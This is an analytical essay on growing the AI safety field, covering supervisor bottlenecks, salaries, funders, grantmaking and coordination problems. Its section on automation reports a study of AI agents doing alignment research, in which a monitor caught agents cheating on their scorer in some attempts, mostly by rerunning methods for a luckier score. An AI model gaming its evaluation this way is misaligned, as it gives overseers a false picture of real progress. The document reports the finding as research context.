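In 2024, the kind of researcher an alignment organisation wanted to hire depended on its stage of growth. A Connector with a new idea would found an organisation and hire Iterators to pursue the idea. Once the organisation had about 20 staff, it needed Amplifiers to manage them. Few organisations wanted a second Connector. One interviewee, asked whether another "big ideas" person would help, answered that "the ideas would have to be really good". Yet many aspiring Connectors were applying to MATS and similar programmes, and MATS concluded that the field was probably attracting too many inexperienced ones.

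Kidd said on the Into AI Safety podcast that training Amplifiers was the "low hanging fruit" of field-building. Training Connectors is much harder because they learn mainly from long discussions with experienced researchers, who have little time.

Choosing a career based on the forecast that demand will move towards Connectors is risky. The 2024 interviewees disagreed about future needs, and Teichman told a reader that MATS had not formally checked how well that study had held up. The reader worried that the predicted jobs might never appear. Someone could spend years developing an original research agenda and find that employers still want people to work on the employers' own agendas.

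### Why adding newcomers barely raises capacity

A simple model shows how the number of supervisors limits growth. All its numbers are invented. Suppose a field has 100 supervisors, each of whom can train two newcomers a year, and 1,000 people apply for the 200 places. A tenth of the trainees become supervisors five years after they start. No supervisor leaves, and nobody is already in training at the outset. If S(t) is the number of supervisors after t years, then from the fifth year on:

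S(t) = S(t − 1) + 0.1 × 2 × S(t − 5)

The field has 100 supervisors until the first 20 new ones arrive after five years, bringing the total to 120. Another 20 arrive in each of the next four years. After ten years, 24 arrive, because the trainees who started in year five had 120 supervisors. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

| Change | Places in the first year | Supervisors after 5 years | Supervisors after 10 years |
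|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 120 | 224 |
| Twice as many applicants | 200 | 120 | 224 |
| Twice as many applicants, and 12% of trainees become supervisors | 200 | 124 | 250 |
| 20 experienced people join as supervisors at the start | 240 | 144 | 269 |
| Each supervisor trains three newcomers a year | 300 | 130 | 289 |
| Trainees become supervisors after three years | 200 | 160 | 323 |

Doubling the number of applicants creates no new places, so rejections rise from 800 to 1,800 a year. A larger pool may let programmes choose better trainees, but even if the share of trainees who become supervisors rises from 10% to 12%, the field will have only 26 more supervisors after ten years.

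Giving each supervisor more trainees could reduce the number who go on to become supervisors. If each supervisor took four trainees a year instead of two, and only 4% became supervisors because they got too little attention, the field would train twice as many people but gain 16 supervisors a year instead of 20. Training three each without loss of quality would probably require research managers to take over some of the supervisors' work.

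In the model, the number of supervisors grows by about 8% a year over the decade, well below the 16–26% estimated for the technical workforce. In practice, some people become supervisors much sooner than five years after starting, and some arrive from outside the field with experience. Others train at universities, where a professor may supervise alignment research without any link to the fellowships. The model therefore probably underestimates how fast the field grows, but more applications would still not create more places.

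### What experienced people give up

The 20 experienced recruits in the model are hard to find, partly because other employers pay them so well. Pay within alignment also varies widely. In January 2026, Anthropic advertised a base salary of $315,000 to $340,000, plus equity, for a *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*. In March, it listed the post on a job board at $350,000 to $500,000, though the new range may cover more senior people. MATS's stipend for winter 2027 would come to about $83,000 if paid for a full year.

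Total pay at the labs can be much higher than the base salary. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives rough estimates of $50,000 a year for a postdoctoral researcher, $1 million for a typical frontier-lab researcher and more than $30 million for a few stars. *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) mentions a reported offer from Meta of $250 million over four years to one researcher.

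Epoch AI argues that star researchers can earn far more than their colleagues without being vastly better. Suppose a lab can run ten large experiments at once, and a star learns something useful from three of them while a very good researcher learns something from two. Hiring more very good researchers may only produce the same two insights, while the star's third insight could improve a product with hundreds of millions of users. Teichman's interviewees call this ability to choose promising experiments "research taste", and he suggests it may be the most important skill for alignment research and the hardest to teach. Safety organisations therefore have to compete for it with the rest of the industry, which is willing to pay very high salaries.

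Universities are losing the same competition. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) tracked 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. It found that the best-paid 1% of publishing scientists in industry now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, five times the gap in 2001. In 2015 dollars, top industry pay rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million now, while top academic pay rose only from $301,000 to $392,000. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) studied 150,000 computer scientists and found that publishing at AI conferences predicted a move to a top technology firm more strongly than a move to academia.

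Pay is not much of an obstacle for someone who can get an alignment job at Anthropic. It matters more for nonprofits, universities and governments. BlueDot describes employers with fewer than 50 staff that can't match the pay at large technology companies, so they look for people with other reasons to join.

Academics who spend a few years at a safety nonprofit could find it harder to return to a university. MATS's 2024 interviews suggested that universities value research that connects today's models to older ideas in AI more than research that solves problems specific to those models. Safety organisations also publish many results as blog posts and reports, which probably count for less than conference papers when a university decides on promotion.

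Location and legal requirements rule out other candidates. Anthropic prefers alignment researchers who live in the San Francisco Bay Area, and it can't obtain a visa for every candidate. Government work may require citizenship, a security clearance or a move to Washington or Brussels. Applying can also be difficult, since some work tests take place in person over several days.

### When a long career doesn't fit the application form

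Experienced people also struggle to find a job that matches their career. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, five interviewees described adverts that combined several unrelated jobs, and a few said the field had no recognised roles for product managers or communications strategists. One person with about 15 years in digital products said organisations couldn't find a use for their skills. Another was advised to show initiative by building something, but nobody could tell them what kind of project would count.

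Hiring can also be slow. One senior professional went through eight stages over eight months, including two work tests that took eight hours in total, for a job managing a small team. Five people on the hiring side described screening for values with questions that depended on familiarity with the AI safety community, such as which events and programmes a candidate had attended. Someone from another profession may care just as much about the problem without having attended any.

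Seven of the 18 professionals came to feel they could not keep trying. At least three had left secure, well-paid jobs to make the change. The sample probably overstates how often this happens, because most of the professionals came forward after reading an earlier article by the same team about problems with the talent pipeline. The study also did not separate people who had already found work in the field from those still looking.

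Employers are understandably cautious, because a bad hire would take up supervision time they can't spare. But leaving a post empty also has a downside, especially for an organisation that expects dangerous AI within a few years. A reader who had worked in regulated finance commented that firms there accept occasional bad hires as a normal part of business and consider an unfilled post the bigger risk.

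### Which roles are hardest to fill?

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reviews about three years of writing on hiring in the field. Żurek had been around AI safety for only four months when she published it, but she notes where her evidence is weak. The evidence is much stronger for some roles than for others.

| Role | Why it seems scarce | What the claim rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Research managers | The work needs research knowledge and skill with people | Mostly the same MATS interviews, plus Żurek's impression |
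| Senior operations staff | Organisations mostly find committed juniors or experienced people without the commitment | Five unpublished interviews, other unpublished data and anecdote |
| Security specialists | Few programmes train people for AI security | A 2023 survey and a newer count of job adverts |
| People with government experience | Much of the knowledge comes only from working in government | A 2023 post, unpublished data and a small number of MATS interviews |
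| Leaders and founders | Leading an organisation brings little extra status or pay compared with research | Anecdote, with no systematic data |

The evidence is best for security. In the analysis that Żurek cites, nearly half of the lab jobs on the 80,000 Hours board required security skills. This shows demand, but not how long the posts stayed empty or how many good people applied. Demand may also change as AI models get better at finding and fixing security flaws.

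Barnes gives some independent evidence of the other shortages. His respondents found it hard to hire people with policy experience and chiefs of staff, a senior post that Żurek counts under operations. They also had trouble finding Mandarin speakers and European citizens who knew about AI safety. On research managers, Żurek's review relies on Teichman's study and so adds little to it, and she warns that much of her material comes from MATS and Kidd.

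Żurek argues that someone can be an excellent research manager without being a great researcher, and that some people who want to do research could achieve more by managing others. MATS and its mentors would benefit if more people became managers, but the argument is still plausible. In the model above, a manager who helps ten supervisors each take a third trainee adds ten places, as many as five more supervisors would add.

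Some of these shortages may come from looking in too few places. Żurek wrote that almost no pools of experienced field-builders exist outside the AI safety community. When a reader questioned this, she replied that such people exist but are hard to find because they have no common job title or professional network. Another commenter countered that environmental, labour and health movements have decades of field-building experience and that their organisers do have networks. The commenter noted that the Sierra Club has about four million members and a chapter in every American state. An organisation could test this by recruiting through those movements and publishing the results.

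Some people in the field also seem prejudiced against former officials, even though government experience is in demand. A reader of *New talent is coming to AI safety* had worked in public health for more than 20 years, mostly in government, and was trying to move into AI safety. Several people told her that former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound. This is one person's account, but if others share that prejudice, the field is turning away people with experience that employers say is scarce.

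### What automation changes

Teichman's interviewees expect that within two to five years organisations will need fewer juniors for technical work. They said senior engineers get more out of AI tools than juniors because they notice when AI-written code is badly designed. Juniors often accept it, and someone else has to rewrite it later. Automation could therefore make it harder for newcomers to get a first job even as the amount of research grows.

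*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner that Anthropic published in August 2026, tested how much alignment work AI can do by itself. It covered ten alignment failures that researchers can already measure, including deception, flattery of the user and compliance with jailbreaks. The study built on an experiment in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), where Claude looked for better ways to supervise strong models with weaker ones. The new study was part of the Anthropic Fellows Program.

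For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks, and the agents could see one another's scores before trying again. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

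share of the gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 had closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark, so a method that left one benchmark unimproved scored zero overall. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

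The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. All ten improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods still worked on larger models. Their side effects are less certain: the models followed instructions somewhat worse after training in all ten cases, and the check on general abilities would miss drops of up to about 11 points.

### What the human comparison measured

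The comparison with people was narrow. Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in technical AI safety and gave them up to eight hours to propose methods. The recruits submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures, and the study team implemented and tested each one. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven failures.

Only the agents could test their ideas, see a score and try again. Their result was the best of about 150 scored attempts, and picking the best favours lucky attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. A researcher with access to the results might have fixed some of these in an afternoon. Chen and colleagues say they don't consider this a direct comparison.

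*Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for people. But the 20% is the average of six researchers' proposals, while the 85% is the average of the agents' best methods over several runs. According to the same summary, Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

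A second experiment is more relevant to hiring. The team started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two sets performed about equally well, so a suggestion from an experienced researcher seems to add little when the problem is well defined and has a good score to aim at. The agents also cost only about $4 an hour each, before the cost of running the experiments, while the study paid its human researchers $150 an hour.

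People still did much of the work that made this possible. They chose the failures and checked the benchmarks by hand, and the study did not test whether AI could do either. It also left out problems where success is hard to measure, such as supervising a model more capable than its supervisors. The agents also need watching, since a monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of those 39, the agent reran the same method hoping to get a higher score by chance.

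The agents' work is most like an Iterator's, so the results make the interviewees' forecast more believable, but they don't show that safety organisations have cut junior posts. Nobody seems to have published figures on that.

If organisations start to prefer AI agents to newcomers, each could benefit while the field loses. A newcomer takes up a supervisor's time now and may become a supervisor later, perhaps at a different organisation, so an employer has little reason to provide the training. Suppose each supervisor in the model trained one newcomer a year instead of two and spent the time saved directing agents. The field might get more research done at first, but after ten years it would have 161 supervisors instead of 224. Whether that matters depends on how much of the supervisors' own work AI can do by then.

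## Who pays for building the field, and why is it hard to coordinate?

Participants pay little or nothing for most AI safety training. A few philanthropic funders provide most of the money, and their budgets have grown so quickly that several now say they have enough money but too few people to choose grants, or too few organisations to fund.

### The main funders

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

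*AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest for people who seek or give grants, compares Coefficient with other funders. Many of its figures are best guesses from public information. Some money also appears twice, for example when Coefficient gives to BlueDot and BlueDot then makes its own grants.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Grants in 2025 | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1,000M | 226 | 70 |
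| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M | – | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | 0 | 2 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | $100M | – | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M | 89 | 8 |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20M | 0 | 2 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | 27 | 2 |
| Manifund | $6M | $6M | 234 | 1 |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $4M | 0 | 1 |

The bulletin's 2025 figure for Coefficient is higher than Coefficient's own, perhaps because the bulletin includes policy grants. Longview advises wealthy donors, and its forecast doubles the amount it directed to grants in the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, also plans to spend on biosecurity and on AI's effects on young people, so only part of its $250 million will go to AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives away money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

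Government grants are much smaller. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research, with £15 million from several governments, companies and philanthropists. Coefficient commits about that much in a week at its 2026 rate.

The frontier labs spend mostly on their own staff. Glass.ai found 373 safety employees at four companies. If each earned $315,000, the bottom of the range Anthropic advertised for alignment researchers in January 2026, their pay would total about $117 million a year, before equity and computing. Little of that money trains outsiders, although Anthropic runs a fellowship.

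### From $9 million a year to $1 billion

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, ran one of the first sizeable grant rounds for AI safety research in 2015, with money from Elon Musk. Funding stayed small for years, and 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* puts all donations to AI safety in 2017 at around $9 million.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which began that year, paid for individuals and new projects. By the time it announced its closure in August 2026, it had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026). The average grant was about $43,000. That same month, Coefficient committed ten times the fund's lifetime total.

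In 2022 the FTX Future Fund seemed likely to become a second large source of money. By September it had committed about $160 million across all its causes. When the FTX exchange collapsed in November, the fund's staff resigned and warned that it could not honour many of its promises. The collapse left the field more dependent on Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient.

In May 2025, *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) still put money first in its list of obstacles, calling funding inadequate for the scale of the problem. It also listed a shortage of skilled researchers and uncertainty about which research to support. Of the 53 experts surveyed, 52 rated at least one research area as both important and likely to make real progress with an extra $10 million over two years. In 2026 Coefficient Giving wrote that there are "more promising projects than there are people to work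 on them".

### How much goes to training?

No funder in the table appears to publish separate totals for research and training. Coefficient gives a single figure for technical research, security and field-building. The largest grants it describes go to research organisations. They include $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving; more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research; and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI.

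MATS has budgeted $43,200 per fellow for stipends and compute in winter 2027. At that rate, stipends and compute for the 2,000 to 2,500 people expected to finish fellowships in 2026 would cost $86–108 million, less than Coefficient's grant to Resolution alone. This is a rough upper estimate because most fellowships are probably cheaper, though it leaves out housing and staff.

The boundary is blurred, because fellows produce research and research organisations train their junior staff. But the comparison suggests that fellowships are not kept small by a lack of money. Funders could probably afford twice as many fellows, but the programmes would still have to find mentors for them.

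### What happens when one funder dominates

Żurek wrote in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that Coefficient probably provides well over half of the philanthropic money in AI safety. The bulletin's table supports this estimate, with Coefficient giving 74% of the total in 2025 and an expected 56% in 2026. Its share may be shrinking, but that depends on the forecasts for Longview and the OpenAI Foundation, which are among the least certain in the table.

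Funding credits in published research show the same pattern. In the classification of conference papers from 2019 to 2026, 120 safety papers credited Open Philanthropy, while 10 credited the Long-Term Future Fund, the next most often credited philanthropic funder. These counts don't measure how much money each funder gave.

Coefficient in turn depends on Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient has been trying to reduce this dependence. In 2025 it more than doubled the money it directed from other donors, to over $200 million across all causes, according to a letter from its chief executive. Good Ventures was still due to supply about $1 billion for AI grants in 2026. The foundation has withdrawn from some of Coefficient's smaller causes before, so if Tuna and Moskovitz changed their minds about AI, it could affect most of the field.

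Żurek says that constraints on Coefficient's public position rule out whole groups of projects, though she does not list them. Coefficient says in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* that Good Ventures is not well placed to support some areas and organisations, and that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last grants Good Ventures makes. Coefficient was trying to attract donors when it wrote this, but if the estimate is even roughly right, some of the best projects are short of money while weaker ones that suit the main funder are funded.

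A project that Coefficient can't support has to appeal to one of a few other donors, who have their own preferences. Tallinn's priorities include speed limits and off-switches for AI. A rejection can also count against a project elsewhere. 80,000 Hours warns new grantmakers that others may have passed over a proposal for good reasons, and that they need to find out whether this happened. Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether Coefficient thought a project was bad or couldn't be seen to fund it.

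Smaller funders have constraints too. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, one of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers says that many of the grants he most wanted to make, such as those to individuals, to companies or for work close to politics, were legally awkward for the charity that housed the fund. Over time he found himself adjusting what he would consider to fit the charity. Applicants who need money presumably adjust their plans in the same way, so some proposals are never written or seen.

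### Small grants are changing hands

The fund's closure matters mainly to newcomers, because a first grant can be very small by Coefficient's standards. MATS grew out of a student project that received $250,000 from Open Philanthropy in 2019, and its first cohort had five fellows. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* argues that a first $25,000 often determines whether a pilot happens.

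The successor it announces, the Transformative AI Fund, has full-time staff but starts with only about $1 million. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* describes typical grants of $10,000 to $150,000, so the starting money would pay for about 7 to 100 of them. BlueDot, Manifund and Lightcone Commons also make early grants, and together expect to give about $30 million in 2026.

Small donors have lost some familiar choices. Longview is also closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026). Giving What We Can, which evaluates funds for donors, decided that it could not apply its evaluation of the Long-Term Future Fund to the new fund, which has a different team and scope.

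### Are there too few grantmakers?

Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient, estimated in March 2026 that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* repeats this figure. Hazell spent about 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. When he also counted leaders, advisers and people in similar jobs, he got 70 to 90. The funders in the table have 107 staff, not all of whom investigate grants, so his range looks reasonable.

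Besides sorting applications, grantmakers check an applicant's record with people who know it, ask for changes to the plan and budget, and justify the grant in writing to whoever approves the money. The slowest part of the job is creating new projects, which involves identifying a gap, outlining an organisation that could fill it and then looking for someone to run it.

In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, writes that a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. He argues that when Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, that money usually goes unspent for another year. Coefficient often hires fewer people than it planned to, and it had extended its application deadline because too few people had applied.

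The blogger Scott Alexander replied that he could name five organisations, including MATS and METR, that could each use another $10 million. He pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires evaluators for a month or two and allocates millions of dollars on their advice. He argued that if this works, Coefficient could do the same, and if it doesn't, the Survival and Flourishing Fund should stop.

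Muehlhauser answered that a good organisation can still have a funding gap. It may want money from someone other than Coefficient, have worthwhile plans that fall below Coefficient's standard, have grown since its last grant, or be waiting for staff to review it. He added that his new recruits would spend most of their time on strategy and on creating organisations, which takes much longer than answering applications.

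Only the last of those reasons for a gap is a shortage of grantmakers in the ordinary sense. The number of grantmakers Coefficient needs depends on how carefully it wants to check each grant. It has already changed its checks, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute that encourages mathematicians to work on AI safety 12 days after the first conversation. On the bulletin's figures, Coefficient will give about $14 million per employee in 2026 and Longview about $27 million. Nobody has published evidence on whether faster grants turn out worse.

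Other funders see the problem differently. The manager who wrote about closing the Long-Term Future Fund doubts that evaluators' time is the main limit on giving away billions well. He thinks the field needs people who notice important ideas that others have missed, and that full-time grantmaking is a poor way to develop that judgement. The Transformative AI Fund says that organisations and their founders are scarce. Each had a reason for its account, since Coefficient was recruiting, the manager was explaining his departure and the new fund was asking for money. The accounts are compatible, since the field needs both founders and grantmakers who can find them.

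Muehlhauser says generalist posts often suit people straight from university, but that Coefficient can hire only so many of them before it needs more experienced managers. Funders therefore have the same shortage of supervisors as the research organisations they fund.

### What Anthropic's flotation could add

Anthropic went public on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its seven co-founders together own about 10% of the company. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) values those stakes at nearly $150 billion at the offer price.

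The co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which would be nearly $120 billion at that price. If a twentieth of that went to AI safety over 20 years, the field would receive about $300 million a year, close to what Coefficient committed in 2025. Other employees also own shares, and some care about the same risks. Nan Ransohoff has estimated that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could eventually give $37–100 billion a year across all causes.

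These figures describe wealth and intentions, and there seems to be no published total for what Anthropic's staff have given to AI safety so far. The shares have only just begun trading, and their price fell from $111.50 to around $99 on the first day. Coefficient and the Transformative AI Fund are still planning for a large influx of new money, and both argue that organisations need time to grow before it arrives.

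More donors would make the field less dependent on Good Ventures. But some of the money for organisations that test and criticise Anthropic's models would then come from people whose wealth rises with the company's share price. Those organisations may have to turn down those gifts to remain credible, which would leave them still relying on Coefficient.

### Why an employer may train too few people

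An organisation that trains a newcomer takes a risk, even if it has plenty of money, because another employer can hire the person afterwards. Suppose a year of training costs $100,000 in pay and supervisors' time. For the next four years, the trained researcher does work worth $60,000 a year more than they cost, a total of $240,000. If they have a 60% chance of leaving as soon as the training ends, the organisation can expect only $96,000 of that benefit. It would lose $4,000 on average, so it hires someone with experience instead. The field would have gained $140,000, since the researcher would do useful work wherever they went.

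Gary Becker, the economist who developed the standard theory of this problem, argued that workers will pay for training they can use in other jobs, usually by accepting low wages while they learn. ARENA's participants do this by giving up a month's pay, but not everyone can afford to.

Fellowships work better for beginners because donors who care about the whole field pay for the training, so no single employer bears the cost. Mentors benefit too, because they can hire fellows they have already seen at work. But a fellow who finishes after three months is still years away from supervising others, and will learn most of what they need in those years on the job, at an employer's expense.

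Nobody appears to have measured how much training employers forgo for this reason. The effect is probably weaker in AI safety than in ordinary business, because many organisations would be glad to see a former employee do important work elsewhere. It will be strongest where the pay gap is widest, at nonprofits whose best people can move to a frontier lab. A funder could correct for it by adding money to research grants for junior posts and for the time senior staff spend on supervision, which would pay for the benefit that other employers receive.

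### Assessing the same people again and again

Each fellowship runs its own selection, although many of the applicants are the same. Suppose 1,000 people each apply to four programmes and spend ten hours on every application, for a total of 40,000 hours. If half of each application asks for the same things, such as a coding test and answers to general questions, a shared first stage would save 15,000 hours by letting applicants do that half once. The programmes would also save most of the time they spend reading the same CVs.

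Programmes have some reason to select applicants separately, because they compete for the strongest ones and want different things. Applicants also benefit from separate decisions when tests are unreliable. If every fellowship used the same score, an able person who had a bad day would be rejected by all of them. A shared system would therefore work better if it passed on evidence, such as a marked test, rather than a single verdict.

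The easiest step is to tell rejected applicants where else to go. An applicant who collected rejection letters from more than 20 organisations in 2026 found that nearly all advised people to reapply. Almost half recommended BlueDot, but that is little help to someone who has already taken its courses. ML4Good does better because it has seven versions of its letter for different cases. It tells people in the wrong track which one would suit them, and tells overqualified applicants about teaching. The versions take time to write, but each letter then takes almost no extra work.

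Individual feedback is more expensive. MATS has given some applicants who reached its third stage long comments, partly written by language models, on their work tests. A reader of the collection noted that detailed feedback can expose an employer to legal claims in some countries, so organisations may be wise to reserve it for applicants who get far in the selection process.

Horizon, which places people in policy jobs in Washington, does the most for rejected applicants. It invites the best of them to a workshop there, pays their expenses, and adds them to lists of recommended candidates. This can cost thousands of dollars per person, but losing them would waste what Horizon has already spent on identifying them.

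### Shared lists and mentors' ratings

A shared pool of candidates would let organisations find for themselves applicants who were narrowly rejected elsewhere. Many application forms already have a box that applicants can tick to allow sharing, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that organisations could use those permissions more. One applicant reports that ticking the boxes has led to invitations to apply for jobs. A common database was in development in September 2026 but not yet public. Its organisers will have to satisfy data protection law and persuade programmes to trust one another's judgement. They should also let applicants see and correct their entries, since a careless note could hurt someone's chances across the whole field.

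Standard assessments by mentors, which Teichman recommended, would give employers more information than a CV. If mentors spent half an hour on each of the 120 fellows in a MATS cohort, the assessments would take 60 hours in total, and MATS already collects private ratings. Making the assessments reliable is harder, as the later reassessment of 60 juniors showed. Mentors will also have a reason to be generous to fellows they like once employers can read the ratings. An employer would learn more from a description of what the fellow did without help, with an example, than from a score out of ten.

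Funders have gone further than fellowships in sharing their assessments. Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka started in 2026, collects applications into one pool that several donors can fund from. Evaluators rank the projects, and each donor decides which evaluators to follow and how much weight to give each. When two donors want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away, so neither has to wait to see whether the other will pay. If one is giving $10 million and the other $5 million, a project that needs $300,000 gets $200,000 from the first and $100,000 from the second.

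The method comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a related programme, which have used it to distribute more than $100 million. Lightcone charges 3% for the platform and 2% for the evaluators, so the fees on a $20 million round would be $1 million. The Long-Term Future Fund transferred almost all of its open applications, with the applicants' permission, so those applicants didn't have to apply again.

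The first round is too recent to judge its results. A commenter on the fund's closure noted that in a field this small, evaluators will often assess friends and former colleagues. Pooling can spread one evaluator's bias to several donors, though it doesn't create the underlying problem. Fellowships could still use the same design, with each programme choosing whose assessments of applicants to trust.

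### Nobody's job to count

Every organisation would benefit from knowing how many people work in the field and which posts are hardest to fill, but whoever does the counting bears the whole cost. Żurek ended her review with a list of things nobody publishes, including hiring needs in policy organisations and at funders other than Coefficient, and a reliable estimate of the 2026 workforce. She said the latest good estimate she had found was from 2023, so she had either missed McAleese's 2025 count or did not rate it highly.

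Little money is needed, since a full-time researcher at $150,000 a year would cost 0.015% of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. But the researcher would have no way to make busy organisations answer. The field's dependence on one funder could help here, because Coefficient could require its grantees to report their staff, vacancies and departures each year, and publish the totals. The answers would need some checking, because an organisation that hopes for a larger grant has reasons to play down the posts it can't fill.

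## Could growing the field do harm, or come too late?

More money and better coordination would let training programmes grow, but growth could also do harm. In 2023 MATS listed three criticisms of programmes that try to enlarge the field quickly: they produce more aspiring researchers than there are jobs, encourage people who end up making AI more capable, and bring in too many naive or overly deferential newcomers. MATS accepted that these were real concerns. Other critics object to where the newcomers come from, and some doubt that anyone who starts training now will be useful in time.

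### Safety training and the race to build more powerful AI

A reader of *The case for AI safety capacity building work* argued that earlier efforts to interest people in existential risk had led, loosely speaking, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Oliver Habryka, whose organisation Lightcone Infrastructure runs the forum LessWrong, replied that field-building has plausibly done more harm than good so far, if its results include the leading AI companies. If the reader is right, the effect of those three companies could outweigh the effect of all the fellowships since. Safety staff made up only about 3% of the workforce that Glass.ai counted at four frontier labs.

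Habryka added that anyone who counts the labs among the movement's harms must count its benefits just as broadly. People now turn to the movement for ideas about what to do about AI, partly because it has worried about the problem in public for so long, and he thinks this may outweigh the years lost. Asya Bergal, the Coefficient grantmaker who wrote the essay, agrees. She doubts that slower progress would have given society much more useful time to prepare, and she expects new recruits to speed up AI much less than the early ones did, because so much other money and talent has since gone into it. Her team funds many of the programmes she is defending. The disagreement is about what would have happened without the movement, which nobody can observe, and neither she nor Habryka offers a calculation.

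Safety researchers helped develop training on human feedback, which ARENA teaches, and the technique also made language models much easier to sell. Another commenter on Bergal's essay worried about alignment methods that work on today's models but fail on much more capable ones. Such methods could help companies deploy stronger systems without any progress towards controlling later ones.

Another commenter defended the programmes with hypothetical numbers. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme sends 500 people into each group. The ratio falls from 10:1 to 7:1, because the capabilities group grows by 5% and the safety group by 50%. By this reasoning, the programme would break even if it sent ten people into capabilities for every one it sent into safety. Someone from MATS put the break-even point closer to 100 for every one, and reported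 that MATS alumni hold eight safety jobs for each capabilities job. In an older MATS analysis, 49% were working on alignment or control at an organisation and 1.4% on capabilities, or 35 to one. The share going into capabilities may therefore have risen, though the two figures may not be comparable.

Even at eight to one, MATS is far from the break-even point. But the calculation treats everyone as average, and a few people can have far more effect than the average person. In *Casebash's Shortform*, the forum user casebash discusses three people who left a safety organisation to do work that speeds up AI. Casebash argues that such departures weaken the case for funding the organisation, however good its research, so employers should be more careful about whom they hire. That advice has a drawback, since screening for values already puts off some of the experienced professionals the field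 wants.

The best reply to the objection is that labs will build these systems anyway and need people inside who can find what is wrong with them. Only OpenAI could trace ChatGPT's goblins to a training reward, because nobody else had the training data. The companies keep their best models closed, and David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study them. However, some lab employees say they have little more access than academics do. Around 2022, labs also began to restrict what staff could publish. A former OpenAI employee said policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for anything unflattering, which affected the projects people were willing to start. A safety researcher may therefore join a lab to do work that is impossible elsewhere, and then be unable to share the findings outside it.

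Habryka judges a programme by whether it sends people to places where the incentives favour building more powerful AI, or to places where they help others understand what is going on. Many safety jobs at the labs would do badly on that test. I think the ordinary fellowship does little to speed up AI now, because the labs can recruit from a much larger pool of engineers. The risk of speeding it up is greater for programmes that bring unusually able founders into AI for the first time, and an average over all alumni won't show that risk.

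### Does fast growth produce easy research?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributes it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. ARENA's participants do this kind of interpretability work when they look for induction heads. Hendrycks may be wrong about its value, but newcomers have reasons to crowd into a popular topic, because they need a mentor, a project that fits into three months and a result they can show to employers. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models, made the same point in a 2024 paper quoted by Transformer: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

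Other researchers in the field complain that new trainees pay little attention to mainstream conferences and so rediscover existing methods. Pressure to publish can have a similar effect in any discipline. The *Self-sustaining fields literature review* concludes that this pressure probably discourages scientists from exploring new areas and rewards low-risk papers in established ones.

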